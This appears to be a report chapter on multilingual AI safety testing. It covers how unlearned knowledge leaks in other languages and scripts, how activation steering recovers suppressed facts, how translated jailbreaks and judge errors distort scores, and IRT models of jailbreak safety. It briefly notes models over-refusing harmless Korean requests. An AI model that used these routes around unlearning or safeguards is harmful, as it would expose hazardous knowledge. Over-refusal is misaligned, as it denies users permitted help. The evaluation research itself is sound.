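### A benchmark in 174 languages

These experiments covered few languages, but Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them low-resource. (Simplified and traditional Chinese count as two.) They used three small open models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each: Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. For each of 27 languages, they taught each model the TOFU facts in that language and then removed a tenth of the facts in the same language, using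 three different methods.

Methods are hard to compare if one has run for longer than another. Skow and colleagues therefore stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the access in the language used for unlearning, then measured how much access remained in the other languages. They varied the language of the question and of the answer separately. The first three rows of the table show the average percentage of access each method removed.

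| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | GradDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the unlearned language (%) | 100.2 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| Removed when only the question is in another language (%) | 91.1 | 91.0 | 96.4 |
| Removed when question and answer are in another language (%) | 63.5 | 81.8 | 110.5 |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed (%) | 18.0 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| Access left in the worst language (%) | 75.4 | 49.2 | 26.2 |

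Removal carried over well when only the question changed language, but SimNPO and RMU left far more of the knowledge in place when the answer changed too. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP to remove hazardous knowledge, transferred worst, leaving three quarters of the access in the worst language. GradDiff seems to do best, but a figure above 100% means the model rated the correct answers as less likely than a model that had never learned them would. This goes beyond forgetting and could reflect damage to the model's ability in those languages.

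Some of the languages that leaked most are widely spoken. For each of 70 unlearned models, Skow and colleagues identified the language that kept the largest share of access. With RMU it was Russian in 27 cases, English in 10 and standard Arabic in 6. The results were more scattered with SimNPO, where Kannada came up most often but in only 5 cases, followed by North Levantine Arabic and Kamba. Russian and simplified Chinese were among the most frequent with all three methods. A leak in Russian or Chinese is probably more serious than one in Kamba, because models usually write those languages well enough to give usable help.

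Even changing the script of a question can recover a fact that unlearning seemed to remove. In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters cut the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When the same question was in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. A Hindi test that uses one script could therefore find the fact either removed or retained, depending on the script.

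### Choosing the languages for unlearning

Unlearning in every language, the obvious remedy, can damage the model. Skow and colleagues taught the three models facts in six languages at once, using three different sets of languages, and then compared unlearning in one, three or all six. A model judge scored the models' written answers.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that revealed the whole fact (%) | Garbled answers (%) |
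|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 |
| Best three | 19.6 | 12.9 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 |

Unlearning in three well-chosen languages gave most of the benefit, but the researchers picked the best three after seeing the results. Their method, COVER, is meant to choose the three in advance. It measures how similarly the model represents harmless questions and their translations, and favours sets where every other language is close to at least one of the three. It also uses earlier unlearning runs to refine the choice.

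On new sets of facts, COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less access in the remaining languages than the average set of three languages did. This gain is useful but far from full protection, since 27% to 45% of the access remained in those languages. The smallest gain, for Llama, was smaller than the variation between training runs. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction was at most 6.1%.

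### Why another test found almost no leaks

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, reached a more reassuring result. They taught Llama-3.2-3B the TOFU facts in English, used four methods to remove the facts about two authors, and translated the 40 questions about these authors into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 answers to the translated questions (2.95%) counted as leaks. English prompts written to draw out the facts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Gupta and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, attack prompts exposed a much larger weakness than plain translation did.

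Differences in the data probably explain much of the disagreement with the larger benchmark. The models that revealed 55.3% of the facts after English-only unlearning had learned them in all six test languages. The model that Gupta and colleagues tested had learned its facts only in English, so it may have been able to state few of them in other languages even before unlearning. When Skow and colleagues taught the same Llama model facts in English, the probability of correct answers in other languages rose by only 0.04 on average.

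The pattern of leaks fits this explanation. German questions leaked 10% of the time and Spanish ones 5%, followed by French and Chinese, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions never leaked. German, Spanish and French are among the ten languages in which the same Llama model gained most in the larger benchmark, and the other four are not.

The two teams also defined a leak differently. Gupta and colleagues counted a leak when the model's answer overlapped in wording with the reference answer by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not check this threshold against human judgements. It can miss correct answers that are worded differently and count wrong answers that repeat much of the reference answer. All four methods had exactly the same leak rate in German, which may be a sign that some of these leaks were only wrong answers with similar wording. Skow and colleagues mostly measured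 the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, which can reveal traces of knowledge that the model would never write out.

The type of prompt also matters, but attacks and translations were not compared on equal terms. The attack prompts were all in English, the language in which the model had known the facts well, and a model judge, not the overlap measure, scored the answers. In a check of ten answers, the judge twice counted an invented answer as a leak and once missed a real leak. Gupta and colleagues caution against treating the two rates as equivalent. Neither rate measures what attack prompts would recover in German or Hindi.

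### The same questions before unlearning

An evaluator could interpret the 2.95% much better if they knew the leak rate for the same translated questions before unlearning, but Gupta and colleagues do not report it. If that rate was already about 3%, unlearning had almost nothing to remove in those languages, whereas if it was 60%, the unlearning transferred very well.

This before-and-after control requires using the same questions, languages and scoring to test the model before unlearning. The table shows how the control changes the interpretation of a hazardous-knowledge test with four options per question. The numbers are invented, and the guessing rate of 25% represents a model that never learned the material.

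| Language | Before (%) | After (%) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 28 | 5% |
| Korean | 75 | 60 | 70% |
| Swahili | 35 | 33 | 80% |
| Igbo | 26 | 26 | Cannot be estimated |

Comparing the scores from before and after unlearning shows that it did very little in Korean or in Swahili, where the model had little of this knowledge to begin with. In Igbo, the test cannot show whether the unlearning transferred, so the low score may not last if the model's Igbo improves. The scores after unlearning, taken alone, make Korean look like the only problem and Igbo look the safest.

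The share left is unreliable when the earlier score is low. In Swahili the model started only 10 points above guessing, so an error of two or three points in either score would change the share greatly. To avoid such cases when ranking leaks, Skow and colleagues counted a language only if the probability of the correct answers before unlearning was at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 higher than in the model that had never learned the facts. When question and answer were both in another language, between 36 and 117 of the 173 other combinations qualified, depending on the model.

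The control also helps with bad translations, because a garbled Korean question lowers the score both before and after unlearning and so cannot by itself explain a drop between the two. A garbled question can still hide knowledge that survived unlearning, since the wording alone may cause the model to answer incorrectly.

The score may fall after unlearning because the training damaged the model's Korean in general, not just the intended knowledge. The garbled answers in the six-language experiment suggest that this can happen. The harmless tests proposed for models altered to stop refusals would reveal such damage, which later training could reverse.

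Usually only the developer can run these checks. Releasing the earlier version to outside testers would give them the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so the developer would probably have to test it internally or under controlled access.

### Knowledge that is absent or only hard to reach

Unlearning experiments can also test the probes. With an ordinary model, nobody can be sure whether a wrong answer in Korean means the knowledge is missing. In an unlearning experiment, the experimenter knows which facts a model learned and in which language, and has a comparison model that never learned them. A good probe should find the facts in the model that learned them but not in the comparison model.

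Plain questions in another language often fail this test. The model that Xiang and colleagues taught in English scored only 11 on German questions before any unlearning, which would normally suggest that it lacked the knowledge. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. It had learned the facts and could understand the questions, but had trouble answering in German.

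The same instruction can also fail to reveal knowledge the model has. A model taught in German gained only 5 points on Russian questions when told to answer in German, although it scored 90 on German questions.

Unlearning provided further evidence of hidden knowledge. A model taught facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish but only 11 in English. When Xiang and colleagues used English questions to train the model to unlearn those facts, its Turkish score fell by 55 points. The two languages must therefore have shared some of the mechanisms for retrieving the facts.

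Probes can also make the opposite error and indicate knowledge that a model does not have. To check for this, Lu and Koehn trained a model only on the real news, and it gave almost none of the false answers. The judge in the study by Gupta and colleagues sometimes accepted plausible inventions, and a scorer that does this could fail the check. Evaluators should therefore report how often a probe misses facts a model has learned and how often it falsely detects knowledge of facts the model has never seen.

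Xiang and colleagues also looked for the facts inside the unlearned models. Unlearning had mainly changed the later stages of processing, where a model turns its internal representation into words. By adjusting each model's internal activity while it answered, they recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random adjustments recovered much less. They derived the adjustment from facts about other authors, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing answers. An adjustment derived from English also recovered some of the facts in the other four languages.

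Much of the knowledge was therefore hidden rather than removed. The recovery figures are upper limits, however, because the researchers tuned the strength of the adjustment on the same facts they were trying to recover. Deriving the adjustment also required the model from before unlearning, and an attacker who had that model would not need to recover anything. A developer does have that model and could use the method to help determine whether a low score after unlearning means the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

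None of these experiments used hazardous knowledge. Xiang and colleagues also warn that unlearning may work differently on knowledge from a model's original training than on facts added later. A developer who relies on unlearning as a safeguard would need to repeat the before-and-after comparison on the hazardous subject, in each language where the model showed clear knowledge of it before unlearning.

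## Finding errors that come from translation or scoring

Comparing scores across languages assumes that the translated question means the same as the English one and that the scorer judges answers equally well in both languages. If either assumption is wrong, the score changes even though the model and its safeguards are the same. Evaluators use the term "translation artifact" for a score difference caused by the translation rather than the model.

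### How an item changes in translation

Small changes in wording can alter what a test measures. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the ten-language exercise led by Singapore, describes two faults in the Malay prompts. An English prompt asked about forging handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds much less harmful. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version changed the word to "Helo", and the model declined because that is not an English word. A simple count would record this as a refusal, although no safeguard was involved.

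Technical terms are a particular problem for hazard tests. Under the exercise's guidelines, translators were to leave a term in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent, so that "artificial intelligence" would not become something like "fake wisdom". Translators also kept personal names in English. These rules protect the meaning, but they produce text that mixes two languages, which people may not write and models may handle worse.

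A faithful translation can also describe a setting that makes no sense locally. One prompt in the exercise asked for copyrighted text by T.S. Eliot. The Cantonese reviewer assessed answers under Canadian law, and Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was no longer harmful.

Translation can make multiple-choice questions easier too. If a Spanish question ends in the feminine article "la" and only one of the four options is a feminine noun, a model can pick the right answer from grammar alone. It can also pick the right answer from length if the translator explains the correct option in a long phrase and leaves the others as single words.

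The table gives the likely effect of each fault. The capability column is for a knowledge test, and the harm column is for a test with open-ended harmful requests.

| Fault | Capability score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical term lost | Falls | Usually falls, but may rise if the term would have triggered a refusal |
| Harmful intent softened | Hardly changes, unless the model would have refused the original | Rises if the answer is still useful for harm, falls if the model answers an innocent question |
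| Correct option made obvious | Rises | No effect, since there are no options |
| Unnatural phrasing | Usually falls | May rise or fall, depending on whether it confuses the safeguard or the model |
| Setting that makes no sense locally | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Jailbreak wording weakened | No effect | Falls |

Faults with opposite effects can cancel out. If translation makes several answers obvious and garbles several other questions, the average score could still match that of the English test, so similar averages are not evidence of a good translation.

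### Rating and correcting the items

The most direct check is for bilingual subject experts to compare each translated item with its original. A fluent reader with no training in virology may not notice that a translator chose the wrong term for a laboratory method. The experts should rate separately whether the meaning is the same, whether the same option is still correct, whether any harmful intent is equally clear, and whether the wording is natural. They should do this before seeing the model's answers, or they may look harder for faults in the questions the model got wrong.

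*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 45,000 safety items in 12 languages, with some items adapted from English. In a sample of 500 items from the Bengali and Malay versions, plain translation by a language model produced errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. Ning and colleagues then had a model check whether each translation met the test's requirements, such as preserving the harmful intent, and rewrite the poor ones. Human annotators reviewed the results. The error rate fell to 12% in Bengali and 3% in Malay.

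These rates could lower scores on a capability test. As a rough calculation, suppose a model answers 80% of intact four-option questions correctly and guesses on damaged ones, getting 25% right. With 71% of the items damaged, it would score 0.29 × 80 + 0.71 × 25 = 41%. With 12% damaged, it would score 73%. This is a worst case, because many translation errors leave a question answerable. Ning and colleagues also tested safety prompts, not exam questions. Even so, an evaluator who used unchecked Bengali translations could easily mistake bad translation for missing knowledge.

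After the experts rate the items, the evaluator can repeat the comparison using only those judged faithful. In the earlier invented example, a model scored 75% in English and 55% in another language on 400 questions. Suppose the experts judge 300 of those questions faithful.

| Questions | English (%) | Other language (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| 300 judged faithful | 78 | 66 | 12 |
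| 100 judged faulty | 66 | 22 | 44 |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so translation probably accounts for about 8 points. That estimate assumes the faulty questions would also have had a 12-point gap if translated well. They were harder in English as well (66% against 78%), perhaps because they contain more technical terms, so the true gap on them might be larger. The evaluator can avoid the assumption by correcting the 100 faulty questions and retesting the model on them.

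Evaluators can also check for translation errors without relying on ratings by having two people translate the same items independently and giving the model both versions. If the model gets one version right and the other wrong much more often than its answers vary when it repeats a single version, the wording is affecting the score. Similar results on both versions make a translation error less likely but don't rule one out, because both translators may have mistranslated the same term. Some of the Telugu prompts in the joint exercise had a related weakness. They were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu.

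### Back-translation and the round trip

In back-translation, someone translates the Korean item back into English without seeing the original, and a reviewer compares the two English versions. The method is popular because the reviewer does not need to read Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used back-translation as the last step in adapting national-security prompts for Korea.

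Back-translation can hide errors because a skilled translator guesses what an odd sentence was supposed to mean and repairs it. Someone translating the Malay "copy handwriting" prompt might write "forge" because the rest of the text suggests it, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong. Errors can also go unnoticed when a translation system wrongly pairs an English term with a Korean one, since it may use the same pair in both directions and return the original English word. A stiff, word-for-word translation often returns to English almost perfectly, although a Korean reader would find it unnatural. Back-translation can also raise false alarms, since the second translation may introduce an error that the Korean item does not have.

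In a round-trip test, the evaluator gives the back-translated items to the model instead of asking a person to compare them with the originals. The items are in English both times, so apart from chance, any change in the model's score must come from changes to the items. Suppose the model scores 80% on the original English questions, 72% after the round trip and 55% in Korean. The two translations together lowered the score by 8 points, and the other 17 points of the drop appeared only when the model was tested in Korean.

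The 8 points only roughly measure the translation errors in the Korean items, because they include errors introduced by the back-translation and leave out errors that the back-translator repaired. The evaluator should therefore read the items that the model missed only after the round trip and find out which translation went wrong.

Nawal and colleagues translated Igbo requests back into English, which can serve as a round-trip test. When the closed-weight models read these back-translated requests, about two thirds of their extra page fetching disappeared, so translation damage is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

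### How a poor judge imitates a capability gap

Even with perfect translations, the scorer may read one language worse than another. The rate it records depends on the true rate and on two kinds of error:

recorded rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in both English and Telugu. In English, the judge has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the recorded score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%. In Telugu, the judge has the same false-alarm rate but a hit rate of 60%, so the recorded score is 49%. The judge's lower hit rate makes the model look more than a third less capable in Telugu, although it is equally accurate in both languages.

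A judge's errors can also hide a real gap in capability. If the model answers only 40% of the Telugu questions correctly, half its true English rate, but the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones because they sound fluent, the recorded rate is 68%. This is only 9 points below the recorded English rate.

### What human reviewers found in ten languages

The joint exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first described in February 2025, compared a model judge with human reviewers. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 new prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable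 and whether it was a refusal, and reviewers from the institutes then labelled the answers themselves.

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers examined them. The automated judge and the reviewers disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili. Disagreement was not simply higher in less well-resourced languages, since Japanese is one of the best-resourced languages in the exercise and Swahili is one of the least.

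The Japanese team published enough detail to show which way the judge erred. The table covers 400 answers from each model to prompts about privacy, intellectual property and crime.

| Share of answers | Model 1, humans (%) | Model 1, judge (%) | Model 2, humans (%) | Model 2, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 20.3 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Refused | 38.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 37.5 |
| Neither | 41.8 | 73.0 | 36.5 | 59.8 |

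The judge missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1 and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. It never marked an answer unacceptable when the humans had accepted it. It also overlooked many refusals. Both errors moved answers into the "neither" group, where an evaluator would look for answers that failed through lack of ability. Model 1 refused more than twice as often as the judge recorded and gave about twice as many harmful answers, so someone relying on the judge could wrongly conclude that it usually tried to help in Japanese and produced something harmless.

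An evaluator who knows what share of unacceptable answers the judge catches can correct the total, but that share may differ between models. The judge caught 51% of Model 1's unacceptable answers (41 of 81) but only 37% of Model 2's. Using Model 1's share to correct Model 2's recorded harm rate would raise it from 2.8% to 5.4%, still below the 7.5% that humans found. Evaluators therefore need a human-labelled sample for each model in each language.

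Disagreements across the exercise arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often based its score on the warning alone. In one Telugu case, a model answered in English with a step-by-step procedure, and the judge passed it because it ended with a short discussion of ethics. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only when they came at the start. This is a serious weakness because a blunt refusal can seem impolite in Farsi, and the models often explained themselves first.

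Some errors came from taking the scoring question too literally. Vij and colleagues report that 98 jailbreak prompts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English because the models gave different answers. Another 19 counted as successful only in Korean because of how the answers were assessed. For example, "4ever" did not count as a match for the password "F0r3v3r". Including those 19 would have raised the Korean-only count by about a fifth.

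Models sometimes answer non-English prompts in English, which complicates these comparisons further. One model did so for more than three quarters of the Telugu prompts, and one did so for 62% of the Japanese prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. Scores in these cases partly measure how well the model writes English and how well the judge reads it, which may help explain why the automated results looked so similar.

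Human labels have errors too. The Telugu and Farsi sections each relied on one reviewer. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. English and French reviewers sometimes gave different labels to answers with much the same content, although Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdict while they worked, which probably made them more likely to agree with it. The judge's true error rates may therefore be higher than the reported disagreement.

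### Choosing a judge for each language

Lee and colleagues tested judges more systematically for their benchmark, a joint project of the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Two people answered 1,489 yes-or-no questions about harmful content in English and Korean responses, and agreed on 94% of them. The team then compared 24 judge configurations and all 2,024 possible panels of three, which decided by majority vote. They rated the panels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding harmful content and penalises false alarms.

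The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.882 there but only 0.754 on Korean prompts with a Korean setting. A different panel reached 0.855 on those Korean prompts. The difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the top score among 2,024 panels on a small labelled sample partly reflects luck. Still, an evaluator who chooses a judge using English answers has little reason to expect the same accuracy in Korean.

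Lee and colleagues settled on one panel of HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2 for every version. Its F1 ranged from 0.783 to 0.864. A single panel keeps the scoring rule the same across languages, but the panel's accuracy varies, so the human-labelled sample is still necessary.

Judges can also decline to give a verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it gave a verdict on only 77.4% of the items and declined the rest. If a judge declines more often in one language, the remaining answers may no longer be comparable across languages, so evaluators should report missing verdicts by language.

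A cheaper test is to give the judge answers whose quality the evaluator already knows. Experts write some correct and some subtly wrong answers in English, and translators carefully put them into Korean. If the judge accepts fewer of the correct answers in Korean than in English, or more of the wrong ones, the evaluator has found a scoring problem without running the tested model. These answers will be tidier than real ones, so the test may miss errors the judge makes on mixed-language or broken text.

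### Language and setting in Korean security tests

If a prompt about an American military base is translated into Korean and also moved to a Korean base, a change in the model's response could come from the language, the setting or both. ROK-FORTRESS tests the two separately. It has 1,235 adversarial tasks, 389 of them about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. For 565 tasks that do not depend on a country, the researchers compared English with Korean. For the other 670, they made four versions, pairing each setting (American or Korean) with each language. Native speakers adapted the tasks to Korean settings, a process known as transcreation, by replacing American institutions and places with Korean counterparts.

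Each prompt has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful details in the answer. The details carry weights from 1 to 3 according to their danger, and a safe refusal scores 0. The harm score is the weighted share of harmful details, averaged over the tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The language effect is the English score minus the Korean score on the tasks without a country. The setting effect averages the drop from an American to a Korean setting in both languages:

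setting effect = ½ × [(English, US − English, Korea) + (Korean, US − Korean, Korea)]

In an invented example, the scores are 40 for English with an American setting, 36 for English with a Korean setting, 30 for Korean with an American setting and 28 for Korean with a Korean setting. Switching to the Korean setting lowers the score by 4 points in English and 2 in Korean, so the average setting effect is 3 points. Switching the language to Korean lowers the score by 10 points in the American setting and 8 in the Korean one, so the two changes interact slightly.

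Across 14 models, Lee and colleagues found an average language effect of about 10 points and an average setting effect of about 4. On tasks with no country setting, 12 of the 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean. A Korean setting lowered all 14 models' scores in English. For two Korean models, the language effect was clearly smaller in a Korean setting than in an American one, by 7.7 points for K-EXAONE and 7.0 for Kanana 2. For these two models, a translated test that kept an American setting would therefore have exaggerated how much Korean reduces harm when a Korean user asks about Korea.

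Translation could have caused the lower Korean scores. Red-teamers, who attack models to find weaknesses, had refined the prompts through repeated tests on mostly American models. Their jailbreaks depended on wording, pacing and cultural details that translation could disrupt even when it preserved the harmful request. To check this, the team rewrote every task as a direct request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied.

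| Models | Fall in compliance from English to Korean on direct requests (points) |
|---|---|
| Five closed-source models | 4.5 |
| Five open models from outside Korea | −6.0 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 15.0 |
| Kanana 2 | 7.1 |
| All 14 models | 0.9 |

The average language effect almost disappeared, but the average concealed opposite changes. The closed-source models still complied less often in Korean, which suggests that they are more cautious in that language. The five open models complied more often in Korean, so their safeguards seem weaker there. With the translated jailbreaks alone, an evaluator would have thought most of those open models safer in Korean. (The two tests use different measures, so the size of the change is less informative than its direction.)

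Some models also refused harmless requests in Korean up to about twice as often as in English. Refusals do not fully explain the lower harm scores in Korean, because scores were still significantly lower for 12 of the 14 models among answers that were not refusals. Lee and colleagues interpret this as models producing less harmful content when they do engage. But the models may instead have been less able to explain technical matters in Korean, or the damaged jailbreaks may have drawn out less detail. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

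The team also checked whether the judges had caused the effect. Human labels on 97 tasks gave lower Korean scores for all five models examined, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

### Literal and localised prompts in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, made a similar comparison in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their dataset, LoDNA, extends an existing English set of harmful questions. Native speakers corrected Google Translate's output to make a literal translation. They then rewrote each prompt with local expressions and circumstances while keeping the harmful intent, and checked one another's work.

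The team considered model judges too unreliable in these languages, so they measured what happened inside open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that refusal corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. Oppong and colleagues estimated this direction by subtracting the average activity for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones. They calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

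retained share = (African-language difference · English difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dot product of two lists of numbers is large when the lists point the same way. A retained share of 100% means that harmful prompts in another language shift the model as far along the English refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do, and 0% means they don't shift it along that direction at all.

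In the main results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, and was often slightly negative. Localising the prompts made little difference. In Llama, the retained share was 27.3% for literal Swahili prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. In Mistral, it was 3.7% for literal Twi prompts and 2.4% for localised ones. The literal and localised differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 to almost 1. Part of that similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same set of safe prompts.

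On this evidence, the change of language matters much more than the local setting, as it did in the Korean tests. It is harder to tell whether the missing refusal signal means a weak safeguard. Oppong and colleagues argue that the models represent the harmful ideas but do not connect them to refusal. In one of their examples, Mistral understood a harmful Swahili request and complied fluently. But their native-speaking reviewers rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages. A model that does not understand a request will show no refusal signal either, so separating the two explanations would require a comprehension probe.

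The researchers also calculated the probability that a model would produce one of several standard refusals, such as "Samahani" ("sorry") in Swahili. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. This method avoids a model judge's errors but introduces others. It does not count refusals in unexpected words or in another language, and a model that writes broken Amharic will give any fixed Amharic phrase a low probability. Models also split Amharic into many small pieces, which may distort the internal measurements. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they observed the models' internal activity but did not alter it to see whether refusals changed.

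### Items written in the language itself

Evaluators can avoid translation faults by having people write test items directly in the language being tested. Such items sound natural, fit local circumstances and can cover technical knowledge that English sources lack. Besides translated and transcreated items, LinguaSafe includes material originally written in the language, collected from websites and with the help of native speakers.

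When each language has its own separately written items, scores can't be compared item by item across languages. If a model scores 75% on English questions and 60% on different Korean ones, the Korean questions may just be harder. LinguaSafe also has this problem. Its scores varied considerably even between languages with similar resources, and some of that variation could come from differences in the mix of items.

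Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, went furthest in avoiding translation. They used language models to extract safety rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages and to generate 51,000 items in 13 language settings, 20,000 of them for testing and the rest for training filters. The rules differ between jurisdictions, so the items do too. This suits a benchmark meant to test filters against local rules, but it makes the languages hard to compare directly. Native speakers also need to check model-written items, and their labels agreed with the benchmark's own 81.6% of the time on average.

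Pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones within each language recovers part of what is lost. Zhao and colleagues paired simple unsafe requests with safe ones that differ mainly in intent, and Lee and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. An evaluator can then compare the gap between harmful and harmless refusal rates across languages, as Nawal and colleagues did with page fetching. This helps separate a real safeguard from general reluctance to answer in Korean, though harmful intent may still be more obvious in one language's pairs than in the other's.

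For capability tests, evaluators can write half of the questions in English and half in Korean, then translate each half into the other language. Translation errors will lower the Korean score on the first half and the English score on the second. Suppose English leads by 20 points on the questions first written in English and by 4 points on those first written in Korean. If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, the real gap is the average of the two leads, 12 points, and translation lowers scores by half the difference between them, 8 points.

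The assumption that translation does equal damage in both directions is optimistic, since translators may be better in one. Questions first written in Korean may also cover facts that Korean sources document better, which would raise the Korean score for reasons unrelated to translation. Restricting the test to general science reduces the second problem, and expert ratings of both sets would help with the first. The design needs question writers with hazardous subject knowledge in both languages, so it is probably practical only for the few languages that evaluators test in depth.

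## Statistical models that separate model, language and question

Translation and scoring checks examine one item or one judge at a time. Evaluators who have given the same prompts to many models in several languages can also look for causes in the pattern of results. If almost every model fails one Bengali prompt but handles the rest, the problem is probably the prompt. If one model fails throughout the Bengali test while the others do well, the problem is more likely to be that model. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, lets evaluators quantify this reasoning.

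### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Suppose two pupils each score 70% in mathematics, but one of them sat a harder paper. That pupil is probably better at mathematics, although the percentages are equal. Item response theory allows for this by estimating every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, on the same scale. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the pupil's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a pupil one unit above it has a 73% chance. Many versions also multiply the difference θ − b by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. With a discrimination of 2, the pupil one unit above the difficulty has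 an 88% chance.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so examiners have to fix the zero by convention.

Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. A mathematics question about baseball averages may be harder for pupils who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at mathematics. To compare groups fairly, examiners need some questions, called anchors, that are equally hard for both. If French and English pupils do equally well on the anchors but the French pupils do much worse on one other question, its translation may be faulty. But if the translation made the anchors harder too, the French pupils would look less able than they are.

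Many questions in translated tests for AI models are harder or easier than the language's overall difficulty would explain. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave ordinary capability tests to about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the other mathematics questions and 31.8% of the other general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. In Swahili, the shares were 63% for mathematics and 69% for general knowledge. Science questions kept their order of difficulty better than other subjects, which is mildly encouraging for hazard tests.

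### A formula for multilingual safety

Zhang and colleagues applied item response theory to jailbreak prompts in ten languages. Their model gives the probability of a safe response:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's safety in English |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) this model is in the other language |
| β | How hard it is to respond safely to this prompt in English |
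| γ | Difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. The term τ measures differential item functioning.

For example, if a prompt has α = 1 and β = −2, and a model has θ = 0.92, the average in the study, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(0.92 + 2) = 0.949. If another language adds γ = 0.3 and the model itself is no less safe there (δ = 0), the probability falls slightly, to σ(2.62) = 0.932. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in that language, the probability falls to σ(1.12) = 0.754. An evaluator who tested only this prompt might attribute the whole drop to the language, even though most of it is specific to the prompt.

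The data alone can't determine all these values, because a rise in every τ for a language has the same effect as a rise in γ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts as anchors and assumed that τ was almost zero for them. For the other 275, they used a prior (an assumption about likely values made before fitting the model) that pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few become large if the data support them. Changes that affect most prompts in a language then count towards γ, and changes limited to a few prompts count towards τ.

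### Models that are least safe in English

The study tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models, most of them at four levels of output randomness. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

The 22 configurations that were least safe in English consisted of every Grok and DeepSeek configuration and two of the five Claude configurations. Different settings of one model are not independent evidence, but the share was similar (6 of 16) when Zhang and colleagues counted each model once. It also hardly changed when they replaced English with each of the other nine languages as the reference.

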